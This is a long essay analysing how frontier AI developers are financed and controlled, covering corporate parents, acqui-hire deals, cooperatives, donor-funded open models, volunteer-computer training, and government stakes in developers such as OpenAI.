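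None of this money reduced Musk's control. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives him 85.1% of the votes before the listing, although The Next Web had put his stake at only about 42% a month earlier. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, says that he elects a majority of the board through a special class of shares and the remaining directors through his majority of all votes. He had also controlled xAI before the merger, and xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status in 2024, so the merger removed no formal safeguard.

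### The 2024 licence-and-hire deals

In 2024 large companies hired the leaders of three smaller developers and paid to license the developers' technology. The developers said different things about the cost of compute.

Inflection, which Suleyman had co-founded after leaving DeepMind, had raised about $1.5 billion. In March Microsoft hired him, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. Inflection announced that it would switch to building custom models for businesses, but did not blame the price of compute for the change.

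Adept was building AI agents for office work when Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues in June. Adept said that its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models.

Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in August for a licence from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In its announcement, Character.AI said it could now rely more on other companies' models because many more had become available. Two months later its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a start-up with a very large budget.

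One of the three gave fundraising as a reason at the time, one blamed costs afterwards, and one did neither. Such statements are not very reliable. A company that has just lost its founders may play down a shortage of money to reassure its customers. It may also overstate the role of costs, because high costs are a more respectable explanation than a product that too few people would pay for.

These deals can move a developer's staff to a larger company without transferring the developer's governance obligations. Inflection kept its PBC status, but most of the people who built its models moved to Microsoft. OpenAI's board risked a similar loss in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff. The UK's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, but protecting Inflection's public purpose was outside the authority's role.

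### Whether absorption is the normal end

Developers can spend more than they earn without ending up inside larger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic did so for years and stayed independent. MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong, and the French developer Mistral has raised money from outside investors while staying independent.

The claim is close to true by definition if it refers to developers that can neither earn nor raise the money, since such a company has to sell, shrink or close. Even then, it can stop training large models and build on someone else's, as Character.AI planned to do.

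The known cases are too few and too different to establish a rate. DeepMind sold itself when frontier compute cost a tiny fraction of what it does now, and xAI joined a company that its founder controlled. Inflection and Adept fit the claim best. Neither had revenue close to what ChatGPT brought OpenAI, so they had little to show investors when they faced the next, larger compute bill.

Some researchers have left laboratories owned by larger companies to start independent ones. David Silver, formerly a leading scientist at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, a European record according to BusinessCloud. The round shows that investors will still back a new independent laboratory, but it is little evidence of whether they will keep doing so at the frontier, because $1.1 billion is only about 2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend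 on compute in 2026.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, and the same three companies financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A large company can absorb a developer, or it can buy a stake and leave the developer independent. Large companies seem to have usually bought stakes when a developer's revenue was growing fast, perhaps because the founders could refuse to sell the whole company.

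### The case for a parent, and the case against

A parent company's steady revenue may help an AI developer afford to be cautious. The $2 billion safety delay in the earlier example would cost about 12% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but less than 2% of Alphabet's for the first quarter. Hassabis told Axios that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, for example through advertisements, which OpenAI was testing at the time.

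A large company also has lawyers, security staff and long experience with regulators, and it has much more to lose in court. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that the threat of paying damages does little to deter a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. A start-up can't pay more than the few assets it has, whereas Alphabet could pay tens of billions of dollars. This advantage shrinks if the AI unit is a separate subsidiary with few assets of its own.

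The main objection is that nobody inside the company has a separate duty to the public. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions, and Anthropic's trust, which has no stake in the profits, elects directors. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, whose directors may consider harm to outsiders but have no legal duty to balance it against profit. An ethics board made up of the parent's executives doesn't solve this problem, because the parent can ignore or dissolve it.

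When one founder controls the parent company, the unit's conduct depends heavily on that person. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter while its costs rose 68%, so operating profit fell 37%, to $13.0 billion. Shareholders at a company with ordinary voting might have forced a change of plan, but Meta's can't because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Those votes would also let him delay a dangerous model at great expense, or release one over everybody's objections.

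DeepMind does not have to raise money from investors, but it still races against other AI developers. By Mallaby's account, Google and Hassabis fought back so effectively in late 2025 that OpenAI declared a "code red" in response to their Gemini model, and Hassabis's critics say that his wish to win distorts DeepMind's mission. This weakens the case that compute costs cause most of the pressure on safety, because DeepMind worries less about those costs than any independent developer does, yet it still has rivals to beat and a parent whose search business AI may undermine.

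## Cooperatives and donor-funded developers

Google DeepMind can lose money for years because Alphabet covers its bills. A cooperative or an independent charity has no parent company and no ordinary shares to sell, so it must raise money from members, lenders or donors. No frontier developer is a cooperative today, and OpenAI stopped relying on donations alone in 2019. But cooperatives have built expensive projects in other industries, and donors have paid for some good AI models.

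### Why investors stay away from cooperatives

In *Cooperatives, Transferable Shares, and a Unified Business Law*, Mikami (2016) quotes the International Co-operative Alliance's definition of a cooperative as a "jointly-owned and democratically-controlled enterprise" that people join voluntarily to meet common needs. Members normally have one vote each, however much money they contribute, and any return on that money is limited.

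These rules suit members better than investors. Somebody who puts in $10 million gets the same vote as somebody who puts in $100, and neither gets rich if the business succeeds. A cooperative can still sell non-voting shares to outsiders. CHS, a large American farm cooperative, has preferred shares on the Nasdaq that pay a fixed dividend. Investors in Anthropic's listing accepted shares with little or no say in the company, but they expected to share in its growth. To offer them the same, a cooperative would have to give them the surplus its members joined to receive.

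As a compromise, Griffin proposes that AI developers give employees shares with ten votes each and sell ordinary shares to everyone else. Employees then have a majority of the votes if they own more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. At the delivery company UPS, employees own about 15% of the shares and have 64% of the votes. Such a company can raise money from outsiders without letting them choose the board, but it isn't a cooperative, because votes still depend on shares. It is doubtful whether this would make a developer more cautious. Griffin argues that employees understand the dangers best and have often exposed wrongdoing. But OpenAI's employees used their power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, and many of them had money at stake.

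### Members who leave too soon

Around 1970 the economists Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich, who were studying worker-managed firms in Yugoslavia, described what economists now call the horizon problem. A worker there shared in the firm's earnings only while employed, and could not sell that claim on leaving. Suppose the workers can either pay themselves a dollar each or invest it in something that earns each of them r dollars a year forever. A worker who takes the dollar can put it in a bank at interest rate i and keep it. A worker who expects to leave after T years and votes to invest it never gets the dollar back, so the investment is worthwhile only if

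r ≥ i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^(−T))

At 5% interest, a worker who will stay for 20 years needs a return of 8.0% a year, and one who will stay for five years needs 23.1%. An outside shareholder, who can sell the shares at any time, needs only 5%. The workers will therefore vote down many investments that a shareholder would approve.

The problem is less serious for AI chips than for most equipment because chips become obsolete quickly. If a chip lasts five years, any buyer has to recover its whole cost in that time, so the shareholder also needs 23.1% a year. Members who expect to stay that long would want to buy the same chips as the shareholder, but the two would still disagree about buildings, power plants and research that pays off only in later models. A cooperative of customers who can cancel at the end of the month would have a very short horizon.

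One remedy for the horizon problem is to record each member's share of the money the firm has kept in an account, and repay it after the member leaves. *Horizon Problem and its Solution* (2012) presents such accounts as a solution for worker-managed firms. Olesen (2007) accepts that full repayment would remove the problem, but expects the majority to set the payment in its own favour, which would lead the cooperative to invest too much.

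Repaying members who leave would also be difficult for a frontier developer because it takes cash out of the business. If a million members had each put in $100,000 and a tenth of them left in one year, the cooperative would owe them $10 billion. Members would be most likely to leave when a competitor had a better model, which is also when the cooperative's revenue would be falling.

### What each member would have to pay

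To raise $100 billion, somewhat less than Anthropic raised in November 2026, a cooperative would need $100,000 from each of a million members or $1,000 from each of 100 million. Few people could pay $100,000. Paying $1,000 would be like buying about four years of a $20-a-month subscription in advance from a developer that has no model yet. REI, an American outdoor-equipment cooperative with more than 20 million members, charges $30 for lifetime membership. At that price, 100 million members would contribute $3 billion.

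Once a cooperative had revenue, that revenue would cover part of each year's compute cost, and members would pay the rest. Assuming flat revenue, Anthropic's funding gap for the year from October 2026 was about $25 billion, which would be $250 each if split among 100 million members. But Anthropic already had large revenue by then, and a new cooperative would start with none.

The members of such a large cooperative would also want different things. Hansmann argues that cooperatives work best when their members have similar interests, as farmers who all grow the same crop do, because settling serious disagreements by vote takes a lot of time and effort. In an AI cooperative, programmers might want the strongest possible coding model, while a hospital might care mostly about privacy. If most members used the model only occasionally, they could vote down an expensive training run that the heaviest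 users needed.

### Electricity and payments

American farmers built a capital-heavy industry through cooperatives. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity, because power companies expected too little revenue from each mile of line. The federal Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935, lent farmers' cooperatives nearly the whole cost of building their own lines. A household could usually join for about $5. From 1944 the loans carried 2% annual interest and could run for 35 years. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity.

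On those terms, an AI cooperative that borrowed $100 billion would make equal yearly payments of about $4.0 billion, or $40 for each of 100 million members. But a lender is unlikely to wait 35 years for repayment on chips that may be obsolete in five. Over five years, at the 5.75% interest on most of the senior debt in Anthropic's first chip deal, the payments would be $23.6 billion a year, or $236 a member. That would use up almost all of a $20-a-month subscription, leaving little for power or staff. Lowering the interest rate to 2% would reduce the payment only to $212. The rural cooperatives could afford their loans mainly because power lines last for decades.

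Farmers also had nobody else to buy electricity from, so a lender could expect them to keep paying. If members can leave, a cooperative can ask them to sign long contracts. Oglethorpe Power, which belongs to 38 local electric cooperatives in Georgia, owns 30% of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. Its members have promised to cover its costs for decades, and the federal government guaranteed about $4.6 billion of its loans. An AI cooperative could likewise ask its members to sign minimum-spend contracts and borrow against them, but few businesses have made such commitments even to Anthropic.

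Bank-owned payment networks needed no such government help, because their members were rich and wanted much the same thing. After the banks took over Visa from Bank of America, each paid for its own cards and customers, and the shared network needed little more than rules, computers and a brand. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, is still a cooperative. Mastercard and Visa gave up bank ownership when they sold shares to the public in 2006 and 2008, largely because they faced antitrust lawsuits over fees that competing banks had set together. Their conversion is therefore poor evidence that cooperatives run out of capital.

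The most plausible version of an AI cooperative is one in which a thousand large companies contribute $100 million each, which could raise $100 billion. The companies would need a strong reason to join. A bank had to belong to a card network for its customers to use their cards in shops that other banks served, but a company can already buy good models from several developers. It would probably join only if it came to fear those developers as much as the banks feared Bank of America. Competition authorities might also object if rival companies planned their AI systems together.

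Existing AI cooperatives are very small and run models that others have trained. Belshaw and Watson had planned to try co/core, whose members run AI jobs on one another's computers, but chose a different tool because they wanted something smaller and easier for a group to experience together (*FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, 2026).

### What donors have paid for

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In February 2022 it released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B, trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. That July, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, which matched GPT-3's size. French research agencies gave the project about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer, where training took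 three and a half months on 384 chips. BLOOM could write in 46 languages, but it came two years after GPT-3 and generally did worse in English.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014, has come closer to matching the best models of a given size. It publishes its models' parameters, training data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained a model with 32 billion parameters in 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. An improved version scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for a Qwen 3 model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 57.5, compared with 67.3 for the Qwen model.

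The $2.75 million leaves out much of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports another 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer that Ai2 used to generate training data, though those chips are not directly comparable. Ai2 also has to run experiments first, and its *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort. If the $2.75 million were the other 18%, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million.

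In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded $152 million over five years to a project led by Ai2 to build open models for scientists. According to NSF, it contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. GeekWire reports that the first computers the grant paid for, located outside Austin, Texas, began work in May 2026. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI spends $152 million on compute in a little over a day.

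Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, had already left in March 2026. Ai2's chairman, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire later found that at least ten former Ai2 staff, including the core of the Olmo team, had since joined a Microsoft group under Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft hired them without having to buy anything from Ai2, much as it could have hired OpenAI's staff in 2023.

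Money from a donor can come with conditions too. Ai2's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. The foundation used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget but now asks for proposals. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that this change had contributed to the departures. A donor that approves each project has considerable influence over research even without a board vote. The foundation also couldn't fund frontier development, since its entire $3.1 billion would cover OpenAI's compute for about three weeks.

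Hilf said that the board had to consider whether keeping pace with technology companies was the best use of charitable money. Ai2's newest language models suggest a move toward smaller models. Its Olmicro models, released on 30 November 2026, have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than Olmo 3. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, training the largest took about a week on 128 chips. Even at $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $108,000.

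### The largest donated model

By contrast, Open Athena, a nonprofit that the investor David Siegel and others founded in 2024, finished the main stage of training for a model with 535 billion parameters on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). The model uses only 23 billion parameters at a time, so it is much cheaper to train and run than its full size suggests. Open Athena's Marin project, which trained the model, had grown from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

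The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute for Marin's 535-billion-parameter training run. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that Marin planned to use 11 Nvidia systems, with 792 chips in total, for about three months. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $9 million. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run's scale as one that "approaches the frontier". The run is the largest carried out in public from start to finish, but its compute is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

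Marin's smaller model, Snowball, is a better measure of Marin's distance from the frontier because Marin has already trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and those models trail the best closed ones by some months. The 535-billion-parameter model may do better, but it needs the same further training before anyone can compare it fairly.

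Chip and cloud companies, or the people who run them, supplied compute or money for several of these projects. Google also donated chip time to Marin for earlier models. The donors received no shares in return. These gifts are small exceptions to the funding argument's premise that suppliers ask for returns or control. A supplier may give away a few million dollars of compute because researchers who learn on its chips are likely to buy more of them. That isn't a reason to give away the tens of billions of dollars of compute it could sell to OpenAI or Anthropic.

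### Training on other people's computers

A group that can't raise money for chips might use chips its members already own. Training a model this way is harder than in a data centre because home computers have slower connections, differ in speed and may drop out at any moment. *Agora* (2026) describes a method that gives each computer one section of the model, compresses the data sent between sections and carries on when a computer leaves. Over 40 days, 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics chips, used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The training was 63% as efficient as it would have been in a data centre, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same result.

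Other groups have trained larger models in this way. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anybody could help train over the internet. The model performs nearly as well as models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, including Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023.

A standard estimate of the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The table uses this estimate for every run except the Marin run, for which it uses Huxiu's figure.

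| Model | Who supplied the compute | Operations | Share of DeepSeek-R1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | French research agencies | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Ai2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 27% |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters (2026) | The Huangs' foundation | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 68% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Owners of 330 computers | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.6% |

At Pluralis-8B's pace, matching DeepSeek-R1 in 40 days would take about 51,000 computers, and matching OpenAI's o1 about half a million. The world easily has that many gaming computers. Larger models might suit slow connections better, since *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites research showing that, as models grow, the computing increases faster than the data each machine must send. But each figure covers only one training run of a model that is now old, and final training runs are a small part of a developer's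 costs.

Running a model over the internet is slow as well. BigScience's *Petals*, a network in which each volunteer's computer holds part of a model, produces up to six tokens a second from a model with 70 billion parameters. That is fast enough for a chat but far too slow for a program that writes thousands of lines of code.

No participant in Agora ever has the whole model. If that means nobody can copy it, contributors could charge for access and divide the income by how much computing each had supplied. They would have nothing to sell if they published the model, because anyone could then use it for free. The arrangement would resemble a cooperative of suppliers and would need no outside investors to buy chips. It would still have to attract paying customers, and its members would have to agree on who could withdraw a dangerous model.

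### Useful work behind the frontier

Defenders of donor-funded developers often reply that these developers don't need to reach the frontier, because they can check other developers' claims, repeat their experiments and publish what they learn. Ai2, for example, described in September 2026 how the AI company Goodfire had used Ai2's open data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test ways of correcting it. Ai2 adds that other researchers have found gaps in its models' medical knowledge. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose training data is secret. Publishing failed experiments also saves other laboratories the cost of repeating them.

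Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, makes a similar case in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He admits that the Olmo models were far from the frontier, even for their size, but says that graduate students now build their research on them. He also warns that fully open methods are falling further behind in the later stages of training, when developers teach models to reason and act on their own.

How far a model can lag behind the frontier and still be useful for research depends on the research question. EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 2023, have been very useful for studying how models memorise text. But the largest does no better than guessing on a common test of general knowledge, so researchers can learn little from it about how a model might deceive the people testing it. For that they need a model capable of deception, and the most capable models belong to companies that decide who may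 examine them. An outside auditor needs much less money than a developer, but it needs the company's permission or a law that makes the company grant access.

Anyone who makes this reply therefore accepts the funding argument's fourth premise, at least for charities. Ai2 has remained a charity and fallen behind the frontier, while OpenAI has stayed there after changing its legal structure. Ai2's research can help the people who oversee frontier models, but it gives Ai2's own board no say over when OpenAI or Anthropic releases one.

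## State money and state ownership

According to the funding argument, developers that can't offer returns or control fall behind or change form. State funding is the most promising exception, because a government could pay for a frontier developer without asking for a profit. So far, most governments that spend money on AI have bought small stakes in developers or paid for projects that cost far less than a frontier developer.

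### What "state-backed" can mean

The label covers five arrangements, which give governments very different control rights.

| Arrangement | Example | Sum | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The US government's 9.9% of the chip maker Intel | About $8.9 billion (August 2025) | A shareholder's votes, which it agreed to cast with Intel's board on most matters; no director |
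| Investment by a sovereign wealth fund | Singapore's GIC in Anthropic | Part of a $30 billion round (February 2026) | A small part of the vote open to outside investors |
| Public compute | Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer | £225 million | Who may use the chips, and for what |
| Public model | Switzerland's Apertus | Time on a supercomputer that cost about 100 million francs | How researchers build the model, but not what others do with it once it is public |
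| State-controlled developer | Saudi Arabia's Humain | Undisclosed, but it invested $3 billion in xAI alone | The board, and through it everything else |

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its power over the company's decisions. A company linked to the Chinese state owns only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary but appoints one of its three directors. The US government holds a single "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it no right to earnings but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. The US government's much larger stake in Intel came with no board seat.

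The United States has recently bought many stakes of this kind. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. OpenAI alone has committed to spend almost twice that on compute in 2026. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, but it sold its last shares in both within about five years. The government made its recent purchases without a comparable emergency, and no single law authorises them.

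### Sovereign funds in American developers

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, which often come from oil. The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX in 2024, and it has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI became SpaceX shares after the two companies merged. Outside the Gulf, GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's February 2026 round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

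Anthropic became more willing to take such money as its compute bill grew. CNBC reported in 2024 that the company, citing national security, had ruled out Saudi buyers for the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. In July 2025, *Wired* published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf. He estimated that investors there had $100 billion or more to offer, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without them. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

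Amodei's message is unusually direct evidence for the funding argument, because in it a chief executive told his staff that the cost of frontier development had changed whose money the company would accept. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial stake, but recognised that they could gain some "soft power" if Anthropic hoped they would invest again.

The Gulf funds have little formal power over Anthropic, because the founders can outvote all its outside investors combined. A Gulf state may have more influence as a supplier of computing power than as a shareholder. OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. A state that owns shares in a developer and also hosts its chips can use either to put pressure on it.

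### Developers that governments control

Abu Dhabi's government research centre, the Technology Innovation Institute, came close to the frontier in 2023 with Falcon 180B. The institute trained the model, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, released sixteen months later, used about the same amount of compute. Falcon 180B was among the best open-weight models of its time, but the institute then turned to much smaller models.

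G42 has both state and private owners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its shareholders include Mubadala. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and received a board seat, whereas at OpenAI it had only an observer. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy American officials. A developer backed by a very rich state therefore gave a supplier more formal control than OpenAI did, because it needed American technology that Abu Dhabi could not buy without American consent.

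Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Humain offers an Arabic chatbot, but much of its business is building data centres and renting out compute. Neither Humain nor the institute in Abu Dhabi has to please outside investors. But the officials who would have to restrain them also own them, and voters in the two countries can't replace those officials.

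### Europe's public compute and Mistral

European governments mostly pay for computers that researchers and companies can use. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It cost £225 million, which would pay for about two days of OpenAI's compute in 2026. The British government decides which projects get time on the machine, but it receives no shares in a company that trains a model there.

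The European Commission announced a much larger plan in February 2025: a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies would pay part of the cost. Split equally among five sites, the fund would provide €4 billion (roughly $4.6 billion) each, less than Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, the whole fund would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts.

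Apertus is the best example of what public compute can produce. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as Marin's run on donated compute. It performed almost as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1, released more than a year earlier. The developers published the training data and excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even text they had collected before the objection. A company trying to build the strongest possible model has little reason to give up that data, so public money paid for a kind of model that the market might not have supplied.

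The French developer Mistral is a private company, though people often describe it as Europe's state-backed champion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for a stake of about 11%. The French state bank Bpifrance is one of several smaller shareholders. The French government helps Mistral more as a customer, for example by buying its technology for the armed forces. These orders fill part of the funding gap without giving the state any control rights, though the company may hesitate to offend a large customer.

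### Who owns China's laboratories

Most of China's leading developers are privately owned, although the state supports many of them. Profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models. Moonshot raised money from technology companies including Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai relied more on public money. Before its listing, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in it. Hangzhou's investment was part of a round worth 1 billion yuan (about $140 million).

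State support also includes subsidized compute. In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing services. That year China's central government set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or a little over $8 billion. Alibaba, a private company, planned to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the fund, so it was paying for much more compute than the fund could.

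China also has state-owned developers. China Telecom trained a model with about a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, but its models have attracted far less attention than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. The Chinese government can control a developer without owning it, because it can approve or ban the developer's products and detain its managers. Ownership is therefore a less useful measure of state control in China than in countries where a company can expect to win a lawsuit against the government.

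### The talks on a US stake in OpenAI

On 2 July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation. Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining.

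Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025, and OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). President Trump told reporters on 5 June that the arrangement "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, Associated Press, 2026). Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out (*Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026).

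Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take 50% of the voting shares of large AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock and give the government seats on their boards. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year, which would cost about $340 billion annually, or nearly 5% of the fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told Sanders he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake.

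Neither plan would help pay for compute, because the companies would get no money for the shares. OpenAI would donate them, and Sanders's tax would take them. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, every existing holder's fraction would shrink by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from about 22% to 20.9%, a loss of more than $9 billion at the March valuation. The Foundation is supposed to serve all of humanity, so California's attorney general might ask why it should give up that much for Americans alone.

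Ordinary shares would have given the government little formal control, because only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors. Sanders's version would conflict with the Foundation's right to appoint them and with OpenAI's agreement with California, although a federal law could probably override the agreement.

Many observers suspected that OpenAI wanted something in return. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), investors said the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that developers may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer". Sebastian Mallaby, one of the hosts of the CFR podcast, thinks OpenAI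 wanted to show the market that the government would help it find customers. He also thinks its finances are weaker than they looked, because he estimates that it had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in March.

The precedent was Intel. After the government became its largest shareholder, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to buy Intel's products. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July, though other chip makers' shares had risen too. Similar help finding customers would be very valuable to a developer with minimum-spend contracts, but $42.6 billion would be a high price for it.

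The talks have produced no announced agreement. The government bought its Intel shares with money Congress had already set aside for chip makers, but there is no such law for AI developers. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for such a stake, and The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody had settled how the shares would reach the Treasury or who would run the fund. On 18 October, Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, still described the stake as "reportedly floated" by OpenAI. Anthropic went public a month later and, as far as public documents show, gave the government no shares.

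### Why money is not enough

Some states could pay a frontier developer's bills. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output at its peak. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic now spend on compute together. Smaller states would find it much harder. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had assets of about $913 billion at the end of 2024, and Anthropic's compute commitments alone are nearly as large.

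A state that can afford advanced AI chips still depends on a few companies and the US government to get them. Nvidia and Google design most of the best AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using ASML's machines. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the number Europe plans for one gigafactory. Even friendly countries can't take such permission for granted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could import, though the Trump administration withdrew it in May.

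A newer American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also affects developers that import no chips. Chinese laboratories could previously rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this remote access completely.

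Moonshot's difficulty would remain even if the Chinese government gave it unlimited money, at least until Chinese factories can make enough good chips. State funding can free a developer from depending on investors, but the developer may still depend on a foreign government for access to chips.

### Proposals for a public or international project

Several proposals would go beyond small stakes and public computers. They differ mainly in who would hold control rights over the most capable models.

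A "CERN for AI" would be modeled on the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states contribute according to national income, but each has one vote on its council. This makes it effectively a cooperative of governments, which can afford far larger contributions than the customers of an AI cooperative could. At its best, an AI version would give many countries a say over frontier research, publish its safety findings and answer to no investor. But CERN's yearly budget would pay for less than two weeks of OpenAI's compute, so governments would have to agree on a far larger sum, which would take time. An AI laboratory might also have to keep a dangerous model secret despite employing staff from dozens of countries, whereas physicists at CERN publish their results.

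A Manhattan Project-style program would put one government in charge of developing AGI. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended one in November 2024. The main argument for it is that the government could combine the chips and researchers of competing companies, protect them with military security and stop a dangerous experiment without worrying about lost sales. The main objection is that it would give a few officials enormous power and push other countries to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals might sabotage such a program before it succeeds. If two governments raced each other with such programs, they could have even less room for caution than competing companies do.

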